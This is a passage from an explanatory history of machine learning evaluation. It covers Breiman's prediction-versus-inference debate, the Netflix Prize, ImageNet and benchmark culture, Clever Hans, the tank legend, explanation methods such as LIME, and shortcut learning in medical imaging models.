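The usual way of interpreting logistic regression identified variables 7 and 11 as the most important, but used alone, they predicted worse than assuming that every patient would survive. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the held-out patients and measured how much the error rose, to find out which variables the forest relied on. Shuffling variables 12 and 17 raised it the most. The two were closely correlated, so either could replace the other, and an analysis that kept only a few variables might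 include one and drop the other. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about nature, and that the goal should be accurate information rather than interpretability.

The shuffling test was an early post-hoc explanation method. It shows which inputs a forest depends on, but not how the forest combines them or whether they cause death.

In the same table, logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables, which favours simple models. This was probably because 155 patients are too few to estimate 19 weights well. The one-variable formula, which any doctor could read, made about five more mistakes than the forest. Breiman tried it because the forest had singled out variable 12, although an earlier Stanford analysis had also put that variable on a list of four. With so few patients, either difference in accuracy could easily change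 at another hospital.

### Replies from Cox, Efron and Hoadley

The journal printed several replies with Breiman's paper, including one from the British statistician David Cox. He called the paper's picture of statistics a caricature, though one with enough truth to be thought-provoking. He accepted that a black box may be best for predicting situations much like those in the data, such as flood warnings and short-term economic forecasts. But he said people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how the epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop in Britain, or what would happen to cancer rates if American doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

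The pneumonia study fits Cox's description, though he did not mention it. Its models predicted deaths among patients who had received the usual care, and the hospitals wanted to change that care. In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox on this point, at least where data are scarce and a policy must be set, but he objected to using data models for everything. Geneticists were already measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, and he saw no sensible way to start on such a problem by writing down a formula.

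Bradley Efron of Stanford doubted that the comparisons were as fair as they looked. He wrote that new methods always seem better than old ones because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. He also thought complicated methods were harder to criticize. A post office may be satisfied with any program that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. Efron held that the whole point of science was "to open up black boxes". Breiman answered that a model that predicts barely better than assuming everyone survives is a poor guide to the causes of disease. He added that physicists had accepted equations much harder to understand than Newton's because the new equations were more accurate.

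Both men had a point, because they were describing different failures. An inaccurate model can give a clear but false account of nature, as logistic regression did with variables 7 and 11. The pneumonia models were accurate but depended on something that would not last, and a higher score on the same records would not have helped.

Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, replied by questioning whether accuracy and understandability conflict at all. His company's clients insisted on models they could understand, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. Since the 1960s the company had used scorecards, a form of additive model that adds up points for facts such as late payments. One of Hoadley's scorecards, with 162 weights, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000. It also did better than a smaller, more traditional scorecard on data from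 one, two and three years later. Hoadley did not claim this would happen with every dataset. Credit records suit additive models far better than photographs do, because their columns are named and meaningful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later argued more generally for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

### Prediction and inference across the sciences

Breiman's 2% has since grown a lot. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of research papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They classed linear and logistic regression as tools for inference, which researchers use to understand how something works, and classed neural networks and large combinations of models, such as boosting, as tools for prediction.

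The share of these papers that mention either form of regression has fallen since 2016, especially in the health, life and social sciences, where researchers had traditionally wanted models they could interpret. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every broad domain since about 2015.

Inference has declined but not disappeared. Logistic regression is still the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the papers, compared with 7% for neural networks and 4% for deep learning. Sixteen years after the invention of random forests, Couronne, Probst and Boulesteix wrote that logistic regression remained a standard choice in medicine and the social sciences, where researchers also want explanations. The results for the social sciences are not entirely consistent. When Méndez Isla and colleagues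 compared the years before and after 2015 by field, they found that regression held its share or grew slightly in the social sciences, economics and business.

The number of regression papers could also have risen while their share fell, because the total number of papers has grown so fast. The name of a technique is only a rough guide to its purpose. Hoadley used logistic regression purely to predict, and Breiman used random forests to learn about liver disease. A count of titles and abstracts will also miss papers that use regression routinely and mention it only in the methods section.

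Méndez Isla and colleagues find a second change after 2022, when large language models such as ChatGPT became the fastest-growing techniques. A scientist who trained a neural network in 2018 could describe the training data and share the weights. Scientists who use a company's language model often control only the prompt, and neither they nor their readers can inspect the rest of the system.

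## 2006 to 2017: leaderboards and the habits they formed

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. A public leaderboard on the contest's website ranked the teams by score. Almost anyone could enter, whereas DARPA had mostly tested researchers it was paying. The contest suited Breiman's algorithmic modelling culture because teams had to predict ratings accurately but didn't have to explain why people liked particular films.

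### How the Netflix Prize kept score

Netflix published 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, that about 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. The data just fitted into the memory of a typical laptop. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, give an account of the contest that draws on the experience of three contestants from AT&T Labs. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If p is a predicted rating, r the customer's actual rating and n the number of ratings, then

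RMSE = √( [(p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₙ − rₙ)²] / n )

If a program predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars and the customer gives 5, 3 and 4, it misses by 1, 0 and 2. The squares add up to 5, so the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.29. Because of the squaring, one miss of two stars adds as much to the sum as four misses of one star. Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9525. According to Feuerverger (2012), a team had to reach 0.8572 to win the million dollars, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

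Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings for scoring and gave contestants only the customer number, title and date for each. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that Netflix split these ratings at random into a quiz set and a test set, without telling contestants which ratings were in which set. Teams uploaded predictions for all 2.8 million. The leaderboard showed each team's score on the quiz set, but Netflix decided the prize by the score on the test set, which it kept secret.

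Even a single public score reveals something about the hidden ratings. If a contestant adds one star to every prediction for one film, resubmits, and sees the error fall, the film's hidden ratings must be, on average, more than half a star above the old predictions. A team that could do this thousands of times would learn a lot about the answers without improving its method. Netflix therefore scored each team at most once a day, and results on the secret test set would show whether a team had merely fitted its predictions to the quiz ratings.

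The precautions seem to have worked. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, submitted its final entry on 26 July 2009, with an error of 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. These are so close that nearly three years of public scores cannot have distorted the result much. But the ranking at the top reflected little difference between methods. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*, the team won because it submitted 20 minutes before The Ensemble, the only other team to reach a 10% improvement.

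Sources disagree about how many teams took part. Netflix's press release (2009) reported submissions by more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries, and Orr and Kang also give about 40,000. KDnuggets (2009), citing Netflix's own blog, gives 44,014 entries from 5,169 teams. The larger number of teams most likely includes every team that registered, and the smaller one only those that submitted predictions. If so, only about one team in eight submitted any, and 5,169 is the better measure of active participation.

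### What Netflix did and did not use

Two kinds of method did well. A nearest-neighbour method predicts a customer's rating for a film from that customer's ratings of similar films, meaning films that the same people tend to score alike. A latent-factor method, also called matrix factorization, gives every film and every customer a value on each of perhaps 20 to 40 scales, which the program works out from the ratings alone. To predict a rating, it multiplies the film's value on each scale by the customer's and adds up the results. For example, if there are two scales and a film has the values 0.8 and −0.5 while a customer has 1.0 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, so the program might predict 0.6 stars above the average.

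One scale might run from comedy to drama. Bell and his co-authors note that other scales may match qualities that are hard to describe, such as quirkiness, or nothing a person can interpret. Neither method needs any information about what happens in a film. They also found that a customer's choice of which films to rate was a useful clue, whatever scores the customer gave.

The teams then combined many methods. In October 2007 the AT&T team won a $50,000 Progress Prize with a weighted sum of 107 sets of predictions, which beat Cinematch by 8.43%, compared with 8.38% for the runner-up. Most of the gain came from a few methods. Bell and colleagues concluded that a large blend helps to win competitions, but a few well-chosen methods make an excellent system.

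Netflix came to much the same view. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013), the company's own account, reports that engineers took the two best methods from the 2007 entry. Matrix factorization alone had an error of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, had 0.8990. A simple blend of the two reached 0.88. If these figures are comparable with Cinematch's 0.9525, the two methods together improved on it by about 7.6%, and the other 105 sets of predictions added less than one percentage point. Netflix adapted the two methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and put them into use.

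As Orr and Kang say, Netflix never used the winning system, a blend of hundreds of models that earned the million dollars. Its engineers tested some of the new methods in the blend and decided that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of running them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) write in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company was still predicting ratings with algorithms from the contest six years after it ended, so the often repeated story that Netflix paid for nothing usable is false.

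By then ratings mattered less because Netflix had introduced streaming in 2007 and could see what people watched, when, and what they ignored. It now chose changes to its recommendations partly by comparing how long groups of customers stayed with the service. Amatriain calls the rating error a proxy that was easier to measure than good recommendations. It was also noisy because people do not rate consistently, and he writes that this limited accuracy to a level fairly close to the prize threshold. Cutting the last hundredths of a star from the error was therefore hard and of little use to the company.

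Netflix wanted its customers to see reasons for its recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe separate algorithms that select what to show a customer about a film, such as an Oscar win or its similarity to something the customer watched recently. These algorithms select the information predicted to be most helpful, which may not be what led the system to recommend the film.

### AlexNet's margin on ImageNet

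The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, gave image recognition a public competition like the one the Netflix Prize had given recommendations. Programs had to sort photographs from the web into 1,000 categories. The organizers drew most of the categories at random from a much larger database, then added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder. Paid online workers checked the labels. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored a success if any matched the label, a measure known as top-5 accuracy.

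In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network later called AlexNet. It beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points. Most competing programs started from visual features designed by people, like the Stanford group's edge detectors of 1968, while AlexNet learned its features from the pictures.

The margin was hard to dispute. The test set had about 100,000 pictures, roughly 100 for each category, and at that size luck typically moves an error rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Rivals could not easily blame the data either, since everyone had used the same photographs and scoring rule. The researchers who changed their minds about this kind of network did not first need a theory of why it worked. Most computer vision researchers had largely abandoned it before the contest, according to a 2015 review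 by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton.

Scores on ImageNet soon determined which techniques spread. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the examples of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals passing between its layers. Researchers adopted both because they improved those scores. The best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

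### What the field came to reward

A new method increasingly needed a record score to be taken seriously. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in his 2026 book on benchmarks, calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that a new algorithm is justified mostly by outperforming the best previous result. Orr and Kang describe how the rule becomes established without anyone deciding on it. A team picks a dataset, perhaps only because it is convenient, and publishes a successful model. Later teams must use the same dataset to show that their models are better, and its many citations make it look carefully vetted.

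Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the merits claimed in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They coded the papers line by line and identified 59 values. The most common justifications were performance, generalization to new data, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and one discussed possible harm. Highly cited papers aren't typical, but other researchers learn to imitate them. The study didn't include rejected papers, so it doesn't show that journals and conferences reject papers without a record score.

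Researchers also came to rely on a small number of datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues used records from Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results, to follow which datasets researchers used for which tasks between 2015 and 2020. They found that use was increasingly concentrated on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions. Many datasets had been created for a different purpose. According to Orr and Kang, the study found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

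This concentration makes results easy to compare, but if one benchmark dominates a field, methods that happen to suit its quirks have an advantage. More benchmarks do not necessarily solve the problem, because researchers can report only the ones on which their model does best.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace these habits to the government's turn to scored tasks in the 1980s. In their account, AI researchers had previously explored freely and judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement. Researchers then began judging progress by predictive accuracy on benchmarks, which gave them clear goals and let newcomers contribute quickly. Koch and Peterson argue that this produced an "epistemic monoculture", in which the field concentrates on building ever larger deep learning models and has little incentive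 to explore anything else. They think this has held back work on explainability, ethical harms and energy use.

AlexNet complicates the argument, because neural networks were unfashionable in 2012 and a benchmark result led researchers to take them seriously. Yet some language researchers who lived through DARPA's tests said that the same kind of scoring had once made neural networks hard to fund. Benchmarks seem to favour methods that work well with the data and computers of the day. An idea that needs ten years of work before it can compete will struggle, even if it eventually wins. Benchmarks cannot fully explain the move to big models, though, since faster chips and large companies' money would probably have encouraged it anyway.

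### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told the field's largest conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He and Benjamin Recht were receiving a prize for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi acknowledged that alchemy had produced better glass and dyes, but said it had also produced false beliefs about medicine and turning metals into gold. He thought such methods were acceptable for sharing photographs, but he wanted systems that affect health care or public debate to rest on verifiable knowledge.

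Rahimi's examples included batch normalization. Its inventors had said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning roughly that the inputs to each layer change less during training. He complained that the field repeated this explanation without a theorem or an experiment to support it, or even a clear idea of what the term meant. He asked for simple experiments that isolate one effect, and for less emphasis on beating the latest score.

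Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied publicly within days that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but said that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that it was dangerous to reject methods because theory could not yet explain them, and said that this attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years even though they worked.

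Later research on batch normalization supports part of each man's case. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise that made the layers' inputs less stable, and networks with batch normalization still trained well. The popular explanation was apparently mistaken, as Rahimi had suspected. But the technique was still useful, and researchers could study it because so many people had adopted it first. LeCun's historical examples support using a method before anyone understands it, but they give less support for not looking for the explanation, since engineers who understood thermodynamics built better steam engines.

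### Reproducible results and a repeated test

The statistician David Donoho has made perhaps the strongest case for the benchmark culture. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he calls the combination of prediction and the Common Task Framework the "secret sauce" of machine learning. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he credits the field's speed to three practices together: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on common challenges. Anyone who doubts a result can then download the data and code and run it again, so claims are easier to check than in most other sciences.

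Structural biology is an example of how much a common challenge can achieve. Since 1994, researchers have competed in a contest called CASP to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for models that far outperformed earlier methods in the contest. Biologists could use the predicted shapes whether or not anyone understood how the model had found them.

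Critics had good reason to suspect the ImageNet scores, however, because researchers had reused the same test pictures for years and kept the designs that did well on them. In the Cambridge handout, eight experiments were enough to make a score unreliable, and the ImageNet community ran far more. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested the suspicion by collecting new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and running well-known models on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

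Recht and his colleagues attributed the lower scores to small differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected, rather than to researchers gradually tailoring their models to the old test pictures. Such tailoring should have made the newest models lose the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier results, but the more accurate recent models lost less. This suggests that the decade's progress was real, but it also raises doubts about the scores themselves, since an attempt to copy the test as faithfully as possible still lowered them by more than ten points.

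Hardt defends benchmarks on similar grounds. He and Olawale Salaudeen argue that stable rankings, like those on ImageNet and ImageNot, are enough to track engineering progress. A stable ranking is good evidence that one design learns better than another, but it shows little about what the better model has learned, and both models may depend on the same shortcuts.

### What a score entitles anyone to claim

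Freiesleben and Zezulka try to settle how much one may conclude from a benchmark by treating it like a psychological test. An intelligence test records answers to puzzles, and concluding anything about intelligence takes further assumptions. They write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for the additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The arrow means that the measurement and the assumptions together imply the conclusion. The bolder the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs and the more ways it can fail. The table gives their assessment of three claims that somebody might base on ImageNet.

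| Claim based on an ImageNet score | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The model will do about as well on more pictures collected in the same way | Well, although years of reusing the test pictures remain a concern |
| The model will do about as well on other image benchmarks | Poorly for the score, but fairly well for the model's rank |
| The model is this good at classifying images in general | Only partly, because the categories, labels and scoring rule do not fully represent the task |

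ImageNet's labels weaken the third claim. Each picture has one label, but researchers have estimated that about 20% of the pictures could reasonably have several. Allowing five guesses was meant to make up for this, but it can produce odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A program that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the photograph shows a dog in a street with a mailbox and a street sign. When experts supplied every suitable label, the differences between models shrank.

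Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship, using interviews with more than 4,200 families over 15 years. The best scores among the 160 submitted models were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complex ones.

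The scores support the claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, especially for young people in disadvantaged families. Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the stronger conclusion that nobody can predict how a young person's life will turn out, partly because 4,242 families are few for a dataset with 12,942 variables, and partly because the survey left out things that mattered. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found, for example, a girl whose grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family.

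The contest's ranking was fragile too. When analysts redrew the test data at random, the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time. AlexNet's margin was far too large for this to happen. A leaderboard lists a winner in both cases, so a contest should also report how much its ranking could change by chance.

Besides a valid score, deciding to use a model requires evidence that the decision rule serves its purpose, treats different groups fairly and does not cause harm elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that DARPA adopted scored tasks to replace grand claims about general intelligence with narrow ones that people could check, while researchers now use scores to make grand claims about language models.

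In *Position*, a paper at one of the field's main conferences, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues for a more radical change: the field should judge research by its ideas, meaning claims about how or why a learning system behaves as it does. He would require each idea to predict a pattern, which he calls a signature, that should appear in a modern model if the idea is right. Researchers would then design an experiment to look for the signature, including cases where it should disappear.

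One of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples is mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two examples. A picture might be 70% cat and 30% dog, with a label in the same proportions. Mixup is meant to make the network behave more smoothly between examples. If it does, the network's score for "cat" should fall roughly in a straight line as the picture changes from cat to dog, and the network should memorize fewer wrong labels. Researchers can test both predictions without achieving a record benchmark score. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks judging methods by such tests would also help researchers who cannot afford large models, because reviewers often treat size and complexity as signs of serious work.

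Diaz-Rodriguez does not want to abolish benchmarks, and he notes that much of the field's most insightful research already works this way. His approach would have exposed the weak explanation of batch normalization sooner. But it would lose some of what made scored tasks persuasive, because the researcher chooses the pattern to look for, the model to test and often how to measure the result. Diaz-Rodriguez also allows the pattern to be approximate and to have some exceptions. This leaves more room for wishful thinking than a secret test set and a scoring rule fixed in advance by someone else. Other researchers would have to repeat the experiments to make the results as convincing, and they currently get far less credit for that than for setting a new record.

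## 2016 to 2021: high scores reached for the wrong reasons

A secret test set keeps a team from fitting its program to the answers, but a program can still pass by using a shortcut. Machine learning researchers often call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that lived in Berlin.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By the summer of 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read, tell the date and recognize musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of such a trick. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, then organized a closer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments between 13 October and 29 November.

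In *Clever Hans*, the English translation of his book, Pfungst (1911) describes giving the horse each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

| Problem | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
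| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans therefore needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used blinders to test whether Hans had to see it. With large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders was less clear, because in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those 39 right, and von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had seen nothing, which made it look as though the horse did not need to see the questioner.

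Pfungst then watched von Osten and found the cue. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten unintentionally jerked his head up a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Other questioners did the same. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the same problem in machine learning, describes the cue as facial expressions, but Pfungst identified head movements.

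Pfungst changed the one condition that had stayed the same in nearly every exhibition, which was that the questioner knew the answer. He did not need to know what went on in the horse's mind to do this. More exhibitions of the usual kind would only have added to the horse's record of success.

### The tank legend

The best-known machine learning version of this story is about the American army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all 100 photographs they had held back. But when the Pentagon tries it on its own pictures, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

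This probably never happened. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), and gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, both looked for the original source. The earliest full version they found in print is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called it a "legend". Hubert repeated it almost word for word in a book that year, but left out the word "legend". Neither text gives a source.

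The later versions contradict one another. The story takes place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the network has to tell tanks from trees, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood. In the Dreyfus version the tanks are in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed differences in how the film was developed, and another writer blamed the angle of the shadows. One man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

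In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked so well that the army kept the final reports secret. An early report on the project describes a step that removed overall brightness from the pictures, which would have made the mistake in the story unlikely.

In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a likely origin for the story. He remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture, and suggesting that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks that people repeated this suggestion until they took it as fact, and later added the Pentagon's test to complete the story. This is plausible, but it rests on one man's memory of a remark, and nobody knows for certain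 whether the talk was about Kanal's project.

Gwern also thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. Modern image networks usually train on many altered copies of each picture, some brighter and some darker, so overall brightness is a poor cue. He cites a 2011 study in which a car-recognition program's score fell from 57% to 36% when researchers moved it from one photograph collection to another. The drop was large, but the program still recognized many of the cars.

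A true story dates from the same period as the Dreyfus article. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a network to steer a military Humvee using examples of his own driving. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), it drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. After testing the network's responses to many different images, he found that it had been using the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction. The bridge had no grass.

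### How saliency maps and LIME work

By 2016 researchers had methods that promised to reveal such cues more directly. A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the same calculation as training, except that the computer keeps the weights fixed and works out how the score for a category, such as "horse", would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

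saliency of pixel i = | ∂(score) / ∂xᵢ |

Here xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel, and the vertical bars mean the size of the change, ignoring its direction. Pixels with large values appear bright on the map.

Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. In the basic version, each unit passes its share of the score to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

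The two methods can rank inputs differently even in a tiny model. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The first method measures how fast the score changes as each input changes, so it ranks x₁ higher, with a saliency of 3 against 1 for x₂. The second method measures how much each input contributes to the score of 2.3, so it ranks x₂ higher, with a contribution of 2 against 0.3 for x₁.

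LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not need access to a model's weights. It explains a single answer by fitting a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into patches.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and record the black box's output for every copy.
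3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible, and show the few patches with the largest weights.

The formula is

predicted output = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

where each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. Suppose a model gives a picture of a husky in snow a 90% probability of being a wolf. If greying out the dog lowers this to 85% and greying out the snow lowers it to 20%, the snow gets a far larger weight than the dog. The formula holds only for pictures close to the original, and it can change with the choice of patches.

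Ribeiro and his colleagues tested LIME on such a model, which they had deliberately trained on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Gwern points out that people often retell this as an accidental failure. The researchers showed the model's answers to 27 students who knew some machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The result is encouraging, but the planted fault was obvious, so the test does not show how well LIME finds subtle ones.

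### A copyright tag on the horses

Researchers soon found a cue that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarizes patches of a picture using measurements chosen by people. It tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The two models did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model.

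The network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a source tag with a copyright notice was printed. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test data had such a tag, so a model that used it also did well on the test. Apparently nobody had noticed this in almost ten years of using the benchmark.

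Lapuschkin and his colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the older model no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model called the car a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the network's answer. The researchers think the network had an advantage because it had already trained on the much larger and more varied ImageNet. The older model also recognized boats mostly by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

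The network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the computer filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For most aeroplane pictures, this produced plain strips of blue sky, which the network learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 categories without noticing this. They found it with a program that groups large numbers of maps by similarity. Changing how the computer filled the edges strongly affected the network's answers.

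Pfungst and Pomerleau both found their cues by testing outputs, and pasting a tag onto a car is also an output test. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue, from the years in which the tag went unnoticed, that studying a model's outputs is not enough. But nobody would have thought of that test without seeing the map. The edited pictures then proved that the model depended on the tag.

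### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Chest X-rays are a more serious case because hospitals might have used the models. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from the first two had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same places, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana score could be off by about 0.07 either way, but the drop was too large to put down to chance.

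Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH's (1.2%), so a program could score well by recognizing the hospital without looking for disease. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The AUC is the share of pairs, one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, that a model ranks in the right order. Ranking by hospital alone gets 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of these pairs right. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. This gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and his colleagues built a trivial model that ranked X-rays this way, and it scored 0.861.

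They gathered three further pieces of evidence that the network was partly doing the same:

- A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, so the information was there to use.
- The pneumonia network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. These scores were no better, within the margin of error, than those of networks trained at a single hospital. Its advantage appeared only when the test mixed the two.
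- They built artificial training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the gap was large, scores on the mixed test rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The third is the most convincing because it involved changing one thing and observing the effect. A better output test exposed the fault, and looking inside the network played only a small part. However, networks did not always do worse on outside data. Those trained on data from just one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

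*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes one remedy. Staff take chest X-rays from the front or the back, often depending on how ill the patient is. To stop a pneumonia network from relying on the view, the researchers trained it against a second model trained to detect the view. The pneumonia network then did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. The method works only for cues that someone has already identified.

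### COVID-19 detectors

During the first months of the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) used explanation methods to examine several such systems and found that they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and that they failed in new hospitals. This was almost inevitable because X-rays of infected patients often came from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could identify the infected patients from any difference between the collections, such as the text markers at the edge of the film.

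Here explanation methods exposed the fault, and tests at outside hospitals confirmed it. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that outside tests are not enough, because the same shortcut may work at different hospitals. Suppose hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed. A model that detects the bed will score well in every hospital but be useless for a patient who walks in with early symptoms. Like the asthma rule, such a model is accurate only because of what hospitals do.

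Other studies had similar problems. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge reviewed 62 studies of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest scans, and judged that none of the models was fit for hospital use because of flawed methods or biased data. This is evidence against gwern's view that serious cases are uncommon, at least where researchers assemble medical data in a hurry.

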